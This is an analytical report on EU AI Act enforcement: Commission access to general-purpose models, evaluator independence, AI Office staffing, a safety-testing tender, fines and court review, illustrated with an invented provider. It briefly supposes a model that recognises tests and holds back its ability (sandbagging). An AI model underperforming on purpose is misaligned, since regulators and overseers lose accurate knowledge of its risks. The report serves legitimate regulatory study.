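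The wording supports arguments both for and against a power to demand a copy of the weights. If a few employees can copy the weights, then "all levels of access granted to employees" would seem to include copying. Nothing in Article 2 excludes it, and the list is expressly open-ended. But Article 2 refers to "access" throughout, and while a separate provision covers source code that a provider has "submitted" to the Commission in its defence, there is no similar provision for weights. The logging clause is also written on the assumption that evaluators will often work on systems the provider can monitor. None of this rules out a copy, but it suggests that the drafters mainly had in mind work on the provider's systems.

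The access the Commission can demand will probably depend more on what evaluators need than on the legal wording. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators use a special API to examine a model's internals or train it further, while the weights stay with the developer. BSA also proposed secure computing environments in the developer's custody. If the Commission can answer its question through such an arrangement, it would have difficulty defending a demand for a copy of the weights as appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

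These arrangements don't yet work for everything. Some use secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that hide data even from the machine's owner. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for very large computations. Evaluators may also need software that the provider's system can't run, or may have evidence that the provider is interfering with their tests. In those cases the Commission would have a stronger argument for a copy of the model.

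A copy also has serious drawbacks for the Commission, which would need enough specialised chips to run the model and would have to protect it from theft. The risk of theft also affects its choice of experts. BSA warned that governments with weaker security or questionable rule of law could cite the EU's example to demand their own copies. That risk is real, but it is much smaller if evaluators work at the provider's offices and leave with only their results. For a closed model, the Commission would therefore be wise to order evaluation on the provider's machines first and demand a copy only if it can explain why that failed.

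### Detail or extension of the AI Act?

Article 92 allows access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The procedural regulation adds model weights, infrastructure and other items. But it is an implementing act, a type of EU law that lets the Commission work out the details of a law that Parliament and the member states have passed. The Commission can't use one to give itself new powers.

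The case for treating the list as detail starts with the words "further" and "including", which show that APIs and source code are examples and that the legislators left other methods open. Article 92(6) also instructs the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations. Uuk read the draft as a clarification that would reduce the risk of long legal battles. The Norwegian government took a similar view of the final text in a note published in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), describing the forms of access as technical examples and concluding that the regulation leaves providers' substantive duties unchanged.

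CCIA Europe saw a strong contrast between the two texts. It argued that the Commission should request access to a model only as a last resort, when documents and other information weren't enough, and should then prefer an API because other means of access risk exposing trade secrets. Its quotation from Article 92 stops just before the words "including source code". Those words weaken its argument most, because legislators who were willing to expose source code can't have meant to confine evaluators to an API.

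A better argument for the industry side is that the legislators mentioned weights explicitly when they meant to include them. Article 53 of the AI Act names them in its exemption for open-source models, but Article 92 doesn't. One could also argue that source code and an API help evaluators reach or understand a model, while the weights are the model itself and need clearer authorisation. But Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and it would be strange to read that as excluding the model's central component, so the Commission probably has the better case on weights.

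The Commission's power to access infrastructure is less clear. Article 92 seems to let it check whether a provider protects its servers, because the AI Act requires that protection. Its power to access a cloud company's machines is more doubtful because, as BSA stressed, Article 92 refers to access to the model and never mentions infrastructure that belongs to someone else.

The regulation's list only gives examples of what access "may include", so it doesn't settle what access the Commission can demand. If a provider challenged a decision, the court would have to consider whether Article 92 allowed the particular access and, under Recital 1 and Article 2(2), whether that access suited the objectives. A demand for weights could therefore be lawful in an investigation of sandbagging but unlawful in a check on whether a company had published its summary of training content.

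### How the text changed

The Commission decided to put its procedures for general-purpose models into a single act (MLex, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*). It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*). The Commission had planned to adopt the regulation by the end of June but adopted it on 20 July, less than two weeks before its enforcement powers began.

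The table compares the two versions' wording on access. The draft's wording comes from quotations in the responses and in PPC Land's report.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the purpose | No test linking the access to the evaluation's purpose | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Contents of the decision | Technical means, components and conditions | Also tools and the deadline |
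| Employee-level access | "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" | The same, introduced by "may include but is not limited to" |
| System state | "inspect and modify system state interaction with the model" | "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model" |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Real-time data | Commission defines how the provider shares it | The same, but the Commission may first invite other proposals |

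Industry won some limits on how the Commission uses its powers but did not narrow their scope. All six forms of access remain, and the open-ended wording on employee access became more explicit. The main concession is the new link to the evaluation's objectives, which is weaker than the "necessary and proportionate" test that BSA, AI & Partners and the Actuarial Association of Europe had all requested. "Appropriate" may mean only that the access would help. But paragraph 4 refers to elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation, so a provider could still argue that the Commission may not take more than it needs.

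The Commission sensibly dropped "and remove" from the logging clause. Disabling a log stops new entries, while removing it could have meant dismantling the logging software or deleting older records. The Commission also added the deadline to the required contents of a decision, as CCIA Europe had requested, although Article 92 already required a deadline.

The ban on obstructive constraints and the minimum technical requirements also appear to be new. None of these groups commented on them, and industry was unlikely to overlook clauses that could require a company to set aside expensive computing capacity. If they are new, the Commission made concessions after the consultation but also strengthened its own position.

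The Commission rejected several procedural requests. BSA wanted a structured dialogue before every access decision, but the dialogue remains optional. AI & Partners complained that providers couldn't contest the terms of access before having to comply, and the final regulation doesn't add a special procedure for doing so.

### An access decision in outline

Suppose the Commission decides to evaluate the model of Ostrel, the invented company whose customer found that it could break into a copy of a hospital network. Ostrel's own tests gave the model one attempt at each of 40 tasks, with the safety filters on. This time the Commission relies on systemic risk. Its decision could look like this:

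| Element | What the decision specifies |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(1)(b) and (3) of the AI Act |
| Purpose | To measure how reliably the model can break into hospital networks, with and without its safeguards |
| Reasons | The customer's report, the single attempts and the active filters in Ostrel's tests |
| Technical means | A separate API connection for ten named evaluators |
| Tools | Ostrel's own software for letting the model run commands and keep notes during long tasks |
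| Components | The version customers use and a version without refusal training or filters, both with written reasoning and log-probabilities |
| Conditions | Access day and night for 30 working days, no changes to either version, and no account suspensions for hacking requests |
| Deadline for access | 15 working days |
| Minimum technical requirements (optional) | At least 100 runs at once and an average response time of at most 10 seconds |
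| Logging (optional) | Ostrel stops recording requests and answers but continues to record logins |
| Penalties | The fines that Article 101 provides for failing to give access |

The technical requirements depend on the number of runs. The evaluators want 100 attempts at each of the 40 tasks with both versions, or 8,000 runs. If the model needs 300 responses per run at 10 seconds each, a run takes 50 minutes. If Ostrel allowed only one run at a time, the 8,000 runs would take about nine months. With 100 at a time, they would take about 67 hours, leaving time within the 30 days to repair faulty tests and repeat runs that gave odd results.

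The decision leaves out weights, source code and infrastructure because the evaluators can measure the model's skill without them. Ostrel could object to providing the log-probabilities because they might reveal something about the model's design. The Commission would have to explain what they add, for example that they show how close the model came to succeeding on tasks it failed at every attempt.

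If the written reasoning suggested that the model had recognised the tests and held back, the Commission could issue a second decision to find out whether the model was hiding its ability. The Commission could order Ostrel to let the evaluators train the model further on Ostrel's machines, which would give them access to the weights without a copy leaving the company.

Ostrel might also respond to the first decision by saying that it has no version of the model without refusal training. Article 2 doesn't clearly oblige a provider to create one. The Commission could argue that the refusals are a constraint Ostrel has to remove, or it could ask for access to the weights so that its own evaluators can remove the refusals. Ostrel might then prefer to make the version itself.

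## Who would carry out an evaluation

The ten evaluators in the Ostrel decision could be Commission staff, outside experts or a mix of both. Outside experts have to be independent of AI companies. The field is so small that many of the people who know how to do the work may not meet this requirement.

### Staff, panel members, listed experts and contractors

The AI Office's own staff can test a model without going through an appointment procedure. Most of the relevant staff work in its AI Safety unit, one of six units the European Commission lists for the Office. Other Commission departments could probably lend people too. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has already worked with the Office on a paper about how much testing is enough, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

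Under Article 4 of the European Commission's procedural regulation, the Commission normally selects outside experts through a public call for expressions of interest, which must state the selection criteria. It can also use a call to build a standing list of experts and later pick from the list without a new selection. A list would save a lot of time. A new call could take months, and the provider might have replaced the model by then.

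The Commission can skip the call if it appoints members of the scientific panel. The panel's remit includes evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and several members study AI at the University of Cambridge. But the panel is made up of individuals, and the Ostrel test involves 8,000 runs, 100 at a time. A professor could design such a test but might need outside engineers to run it.

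The last route is a contract under the EU's ordinary procurement rules. It suits large tests best, because a company or research institute can supply a whole team.

### The independence test

Independent experts must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, including independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 3 of the procedural regulation lists what the Commission must consider when it judges this:

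- whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources with a provider
- whether the Commission has appointed the expert to conduct evaluations before
- whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

The expert must also declare any interests and remain independent throughout the appointment.

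The Commission only has to take these factors into account, so none of them disqualifies anyone automatically. It needs that freedom because the factor about contracts, read literally, covers even a researcher who pays a provider for a chatbot subscription. The Commission will presumably ignore subscriptions, but a paid testing contract is harder to ignore.

The factor about earlier appointments is odd, since working for the Commission doesn't make anyone dependent on an AI company. The drafters may have worried that an evaluator who depends on Commission contracts for income will find whatever the Commission hopes to find. The regulation doesn't specify how much weight to give an earlier appointment. Repeat appointments will be hard to avoid, since Lawfare describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the AI Office's own staff.

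People mostly learn to test frontier models by working at the companies that build them or by testing models for those companies. Outside testers such as Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually sign an agreement with the developer about access and secrecy, even if they aren't paid. The Commission would have to consider any such recent agreement, even when it wanted to evaluate a different company's model.

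Independence matters because testing involves a lot of judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that somebody has to decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She is writing about providers, but evaluators face the same decisions. An evaluator that hoped for more work from the provider it was testing would have a reason to stop early.

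Excluding everyone with industry experience could leave the work to inexperienced evaluators, who may give a model poor instructions or unsuitable tools and conclude that it can't do something it can. The provider is unlikely to point out these mistakes, because they make its model look safer than it is.

Suppose three candidates apply to evaluate Ostrel's model. The first is an engineer who left Ostrel 14 months ago and still owns shares in it. Her employment falls outside the 12-month minimum, but the Commission can look further back because the rule says "at least", and her shares are also a good reason to reject her. The second is a testing firm whose contract with one of Ostrel's rivals ended six months ago. It has no obvious reason to favour Ostrel, though it might hope to please the rival. The Commission could appoint it but should record why. The third is a university group with no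 ties to any provider and no experience of long hacking tests. The Commission could pair the group with experienced staff from the AI Office.

Article 3 doesn't apply to those staff, so a safety engineer can leave a large AI company and join the Office without passing its test. The EU's staff rules do bar officials from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence. Early recruits to the safety unit came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. So the Commission may find it easier to hire an experienced evaluator than to appoint one as an independent expert.

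These rules cover only people who test for the Commission. The AI Office is developing a separate scoring system for evaluators whom providers choose. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes this system.

### What a provider can do about an expert it distrusts

A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that an expert doesn't meet the criteria, but it can't veto the appointment. Article 3 refers to experts the Commission has already appointed, so the provider's formal chance to object comes after the choice. The provider needs to know who the experts are to object, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to name them by any particular date. An objection doesn't suspend the evaluation or oblige the Commission to reply within a set time.

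The Commission may end an appointment on the basis of such an objection only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. Showing a strong likelihood of bias would not be enough. Article 3(6) also contains a drafting mistake, because it refers to observations under paragraph 4 when the right to make them is in paragraph 5. This is unlikely to matter, since paragraph 4 doesn't mention observations.

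The threshold for dismissing an expert is lower if circumstances have changed since the appointment. The Commission may then dismiss the expert if the change puts their independence in "serious doubt". It may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

If Ostrel discovers that an evaluator owns shares in a rival company, the standard of proof depends, strangely, on when he bought them. Serious doubt is enough if he bought them last week, but if he owned them all along and left them out of his declaration, his circumstances haven't changed, and Ostrel has to meet the much higher standard. The Commission could perhaps treat the discovery itself as a change, but that stretches the wording. It would have been more sensible to apply the "serious doubt" standard to both cases.

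There are good reasons to set a fairly high bar for objections to evaluators. Nearly every experienced evaluator has some tie to the industry, and a provider could delay an evaluation for months by contesting evaluators one at a time. But the Commission has its own reasons to take a convincing objection seriously. If it fined a provider based on a biased expert's findings, the provider could challenge those findings in the EU courts, citing both the criteria in Article 92 and its right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to have its affairs handled impartially.

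### How many people the AI Office has

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

Press counts from the start of enforcement are a little lower. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, reported 37 officials. The difference may depend on who counts as staff, because the Commission also employs people on temporary contracts and borrows experts from national governments.

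These counts combine people who can test a model with the rest of the unit, which also produced the Code of Practice and handles talks with providers. Fewer than 40 people, perhaps far fewer, could therefore run something like the Ostrel evaluation.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them around 1 August, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported an expansion by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. That figure is close to both the number of planned posts and the safety unit's existing size, so it probably shouldn't be added to either.

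Even with all 40 posts filled, the two units would have about 110 people, many of them lawyers and policy staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* cited an estimate by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet that supervising the most powerful models would probably take over 150 people, compared with roughly 35 in August. It attributed the slow hiring largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which make it hard to compete with salaries at AI companies.

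The Office also took a long time to fill its senior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who leads the Office, ran it in the meantime. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the post had been filled. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU digital policy but, as tportal noted, no direct experience in AI safety.

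The post of lead scientific adviser was vacant for even longer. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. The job advertisement, as quoted by Euronews (2025), emphasised testing and evaluating general-purpose models. Alessandro Abate's appointment became public around the start of enforcement. He had joined the scientific panel only that June, according to Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*. He works on the verification and control of systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous systems, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Verification means checking, often by mathematical proof, that a system stays within set limits. No one can yet do this for the general behaviour of a large language model, but his background should help him judge how much a set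 of test results proves.

### The 2025 tender for outside help

The Commission started buying technical help before its enforcement powers began. In 2025 it launched a €9.08 million tender for AI safety work, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, and the EU's Digital Europe Programme funded the tender, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

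The tender has six lots, five of them on particular risks. The values below for those five come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and the sixth value is the total minus the other five. These are tender values, so the signed contracts may be worth less.

| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractors named in their own announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
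| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
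| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | None |

The European Commission's tender notice, as reproduced on a Lithuanian site, describes similar tasks for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes serious. They then adapt existing public tests and build new ones that remain private to the Commission. They also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

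On request, they carry out complex evaluations, including red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, usually by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work on the first lot. SecureBio (2026) is contributing its existing test of models' virology knowledge, the Virology Capabilities Test, and will compare models' scores with those of human experts. Technopolis Group began work on sociotechnical risks in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028.

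These announcements date from the start of the contracts, so they list what the contractors promised, not what they have delivered. Outsiders may never see much of the result, since the most useful tests have to remain secret. The budget is small for the amount of work. Lot 1 averages at most €600,000 a year over three years, shared by six organisations, and has to cover workshops, new tests, red-teaming and briefings on four types of weapon.

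The contractors aren't necessarily independent experts within the meaning of Article 92. A company that only supplies test questions doesn't carry out an evaluation. If its staff used access that a provider had been ordered to give, they would probably be carrying one out, and the Commission would then have to apply the independence and security rules of Article 3. The tender notice cites Article 92 in describing the tasks the Office needs help with, but the Commission published the notice about a year before adopting those rules. The Commission may therefore have to check its contractors again before they test a provider's model on its behalf.

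Britain has spent far more on testing. According to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, its AI Security Institute already had over 150 staff in early 2025, while the AI Office had about 85, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss was arguing for a larger Office, but the gap was real. In mid-2026, the Office's safety unit was still only about a quarter of the size the British institute had been in early 2025.

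The British government gave the institute's predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023, more than ten times the value of the EU tender. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the tender pays only for contractors, while the British funding also had to cover salaries and other costs.

The UK institute has gained access to models even though it can't compel companies to provide it. In May 2026 it was the only public body in Europe to have tested Claude Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies have more reason to cooperate with testers who can tell them something useful about their models, so more skilled staff would help the AI Office even when it doesn't use its legal powers.

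### Keeping the access secure

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, particularly trade secrets and source code. Under its second paragraph, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The procedural regulation extends that paragraph to independent experts, with the necessary adjustments.

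A provider that objects to handing over a copy of its weights could rely on the words "strictly necessary" in Article 78, which are stricter than the requirement in Article 2 of the procedural regulation that access be "appropriate". The Commission could reply that Article 78 limits the data it collects, not how its evaluators may use a model on the provider's own machines. That reply would support access through an API, but not a demand for a copy of the weights, because the copy would itself be data the Commission collects.

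The duty to delete can also conflict with the need to keep evidence. If an evaluation might lead to a fine, the Commission needs to keep the evidence until any court case is over, which could take years. It will need the test records for that long, but it would rarely need the weights.

Experts must also comply with Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy on EU officials even after they leave their posts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has security protocols or has access to someone else's. A professor could therefore rely on a university's systems, or perhaps the Commission's. The expert must maintain suitable protocols until the appointment ends.

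The regulation doesn't name a security standard, require background checks, or specify where evaluators must work. The Commission can adapt its precautions to the kind of access evaluators have, which makes sense because giving them a week of ordinary API access is far less risky than giving them a copy of the weights. But providers can't tell from the regulation how well the Commission would protect their models.

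An evaluation involves several things that attackers might want to steal. A login to a model without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal, although the provider could cancel it once someone noticed the theft. The results are also sensitive, since a report that explains exactly how a model broke into a hospital network could help someone do the same. Stolen weights would be the worst loss, and if the Commission collected weights from several companies, an attacker could steal in one break-in what would otherwise take several.

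In May 2026, the Commission was discussing access to a new OpenAI model. The Decoder reported that Politico asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing, since access could itself become a security risk. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said only that it would take the necessary precautions where needed. The Commission hadn't yet decided who would get access. The candidates included the AI Office, the department it belongs to, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

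The procedural regulation, adopted two months later, doesn't mention a secure facility or a place to store weights. Lot 6 of the tender does include cloud support for running tests on AI agents, but the notice's summary doesn't identify the cloud company or specify whether the system could hold a provider's weights. The choice of company will matter because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and also develop AI models. If the Office ran its private tests on Google's machines, for instance, it would need strong protection to keep the questions secret from a company whose models it might later evaluate.

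Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. The Commission would then not need to store model weights, but its evaluators would find it harder to keep their test questions secret while working alongside the company's staff.

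## What happens if a provider refuses access

If a provider ignores a Commission decision requiring access to its model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and, in a serious case, ask it to take the model off the EU market. The Commission can't seize the model or fine the provider for each day of delay. A provider willing to risk the fine could therefore probably keep refusing access for months.

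### The fine

Under Article 101(1)(d), the Commission can fine a provider for failing to give access (consolidated text in European Commission, *Article 101*). It doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule, but it must find that the provider failed "intentionally or negligently". Ostrel would act intentionally if its managers decided to refuse access. It could act negligently if its security system kept suspending the evaluators' accounts and nobody fixed the problem. An outage that Ostrel couldn't have prevented shouldn't count as either.

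A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €0.6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
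| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of that amount. Article 99 fines, which mainly concern AI systems, are capped at the lower of the two limits for small and medium-sized companies. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council extended that relief to somewhat larger firms for most of these fines. Article 101 has no such relief, so a small model provider would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

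Suppose Ostrel has a turnover of €40 billion and refuses access for six months. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, but the Act has no scale for setting the amount. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, along with any commitments Ostrel has made under a code of practice. The Commission would probably stress that the refusal left the model's suspected ability to attack hospitals untested. Ostrel might get a lower fine if it had offered a workable alternative, such as access to the same version of the model at its own offices.

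The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for refusing access, the same ceiling as for breaking the testing rules in Article 55. That is sensible, because a provider with something to hide might otherwise find it cheaper to refuse. The ceiling is high for a refusal to cooperate. By comparison, a company that obstructs an inspection under the EU's rules on foreign subsidies risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*.

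### No daily penalties for models

Neither Article 101 nor the European Commission's procedural regulation gives the Commission the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of delay, on model providers. Article 101 mentions these payments in its sentence on how to set the amount of a penalty, but its opening words authorise only fines. The procedural regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but it is an implementing act and can't add a new penalty.

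The Digital Omnibus created daily penalties in July 2026, but only for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the new *Article 75c*, the Office can use them to make a company submit to an investigation or inspection, among other things. The text caps them at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day, which presumably means 5% of an average day's turnover, like the cap in the EU's foreign subsidies rules.

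At a turnover of €40 billion, such a payment would come to about €5.5 million a day and would take 219 days to reach €1.2 billion. So the fine for refusing model access is large enough, but it comes only at the end of a procedure that has no deadline for the Commission. A daily payment would give Ostrel a reason to reconsider its refusal each day.

Ostrel must still comply with the access decision after paying the fine. If it kept refusing, the Commission could probably fine it again for the later period, though this isn't explicit in the Act. Adopting a new access decision with a new deadline would be safer for the Commission, because a second refusal would then clearly be a separate failure to comply.

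The Commission might also try to use its powers over AI systems. If Ostrel sold a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office could order access to the chatbot and threaten Ostrel with daily penalty payments for refusing to submit to an investigation. The investigation would have to concern the chatbot's compliance with the Act, so it would be a poor substitute for testing the model without its safeguards.

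### Changing, restricting or withdrawing the model

Article 93 also lets the Commission request measures "where necessary and appropriate". Despite the word "request", a provider that fails to comply risks a separate fine under Article 101.

The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU. This power doesn't extend to Article 92, so the Commission can't use it to enforce access.

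The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate risks, for example by strengthening safeguards, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. A provider can therefore make this power harder to use by refusing access. The AI Office could still test the customer version through an ordinary account, and if that version broke into the copy of the hospital network, the result might be enough to establish such a concern.

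Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model without first evaluating it, which makes these measures the strongest response to a refusal. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. Withdrawal would normally stop further supply, while recall would also cover copies already supplied. A provider can shut down a model on its own servers in minutes, but it can't retrieve weights that others have downloaded.

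The Commission could argue that a model shouldn't stay on the market if its provider won't let anyone check it. Ostrel would reply that a refusal isn't evidence of danger and that a fine is the milder remedy. A court would probably want independent evidence of risk before it upheld a withdrawal. The Belgian firm's report would help the Commission, especially if the Office had reproduced the break-in.

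Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk at EU level, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The offer must concern risk mitigation, so a promise only to give access later might not qualify. Article 101 doesn't list breaking a binding commitment as a separate ground for a fine, though Article 75c does for AI systems. For models, the procedural regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings.

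Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

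A missed access deadline would easily meet the infringement condition, but wouldn't on its own establish urgency. The Commission could meet both conditions if Ostrel refused access while criminals were using its model to attack hospitals, but almost certainly couldn't if Ostrel refused access for a routine check of its documentation.

The power to impose interim measures has a weaker legal basis than the others, because the AI Act's articles on supervising models don't mention such measures. Ostrel could argue that a ban is too serious to count as a procedural detail. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it seek a restriction and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. Breaching an interim measure isn't a listed ground for a fine, so the Commission might do better to request the same restriction under Article 93.

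### The provider's rights, before access and before a fine

Most of the detailed procedural rights apply only when the Commission is preparing a fine. By then, a provider that complied with the access decision has already given access to its model.

| Right | Before the provider must open its model | Before a fine |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 working days to comment on a planned decision | Probably, except in urgent cases | The more specific rules below apply |
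| Longer deadline on a reasoned request | Yes, if the Commission agrees | Yes, if the Commission agrees |
| Preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply | No | Yes |
| Access to the Commission's file | No | Yes, after the preliminary findings |
| Procedure for protecting business secrets in the file | No, but the general confidentiality duty applies | Yes |
| Limitation period | No | Yes |

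The 10 working days come from a separate law on product safety checks. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends a provision of that law to model providers, with the necessary adjustments. The provision, found in *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires authorities to state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order" and to hear the company first, unless the matter is too urgent.

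Ostrel should get a chance to comment on the planned access, because this rule covers "any" decision and the procedural regulation calls a demand for access a decision. That partly meets AI & Partners' complaint that providers couldn't contest the terms before complying. If the Commission argued that the rule was meant for measures such as product recalls, and that a demand for access merely gathers evidence, this wording would count against it.

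Once the decision arrives, Ostrel can ask for a longer deadline. The 15 working days start on the next working day, so if Ostrel receives the decision on a Monday and there are no public holidays, they end on the Monday three weeks later. The request must include specifics, such as the time Ostrel's engineers need to set up a separate server, and sending it does not in itself pause the deadline.

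If Ostrel still refuses, the Commission can open proceedings for a fine. It must send preliminary findings, which set out what it believes Ostrel did wrong, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. That should be enough for a dispute about a missed deadline, but it might not be for one about whether a slow or filtered connection amounted to access.

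Ostrel can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they may not show it to Ostrel. This protects competitors, but it also means that Ostrel's own engineers, who may understand the evidence best, can't read all of it.

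The right to see the file doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, so Ostrel might never read the Board's advice on whether to evaluate its model. The Commission may still disclose these documents if it needs them to prove an infringement.

Ostrel's own secrets get similar protection. The Commission can require Ostrel to mark each secret, justify keeping it confidential and supply a redacted version. If Ostrel doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission intends to disclose something anyway, it must warn Ostrel and allow a week for objections. An objection doesn't block disclosure, but the Commission must then issue a decision giving its reasons and wait at least another week.

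The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the period starts when it ends, so a provider can't make the period run out by continuing to refuse. If Ostrel opened its model in March 2029, the Commission would have until March 2034. A new investigative step would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

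If Ostrel gives access late, the Commission may close the case but can still fine Ostrel for the delay. If the Belgian firm's complaint had started the proceedings, the Commission would have to give the firm a chance to comment before closing the case. The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, Ostrel misled it or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

### Going to court

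Ostrel can challenge the access decision without waiting for a fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* quotes the Act's preamble, which states that the EU's Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions made under the Act. The EU treaties normally give a company two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. If Ostrel missed that deadline, it probably could not challenge the access decision in a later case about the fine.

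A challenge doesn't suspend the decision. Ostrel would have to apply separately for a suspension and show that it had a serious case and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The court would then weigh that harm against the public interest in testing the model.

The nearest precedent concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. During an inspection under the EU's foreign subsidies rules, the Commission demanded the mailboxes of Chinese employees, which were on servers in China. Nuctech's EU subsidiaries asked the General Court to suspend the demand, but its president refused in August 2024 (Skadden, *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, 2024). Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports that the Court of Justice upheld the president's decision because the companies hadn't shown urgency, and describes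 the main case as still undecided.

A model provider's chances of getting the Commission's decision suspended would depend on the access involved. The provider would struggle to show irreparable harm from ten API accounts that it could close the next day. It would have a much better argument against handing over a copy of its weights, because a later judgment could not undo a leak. The Commission would point to its confidentiality duties, so the court might look closely at how securely the Commission planned to store the copy.

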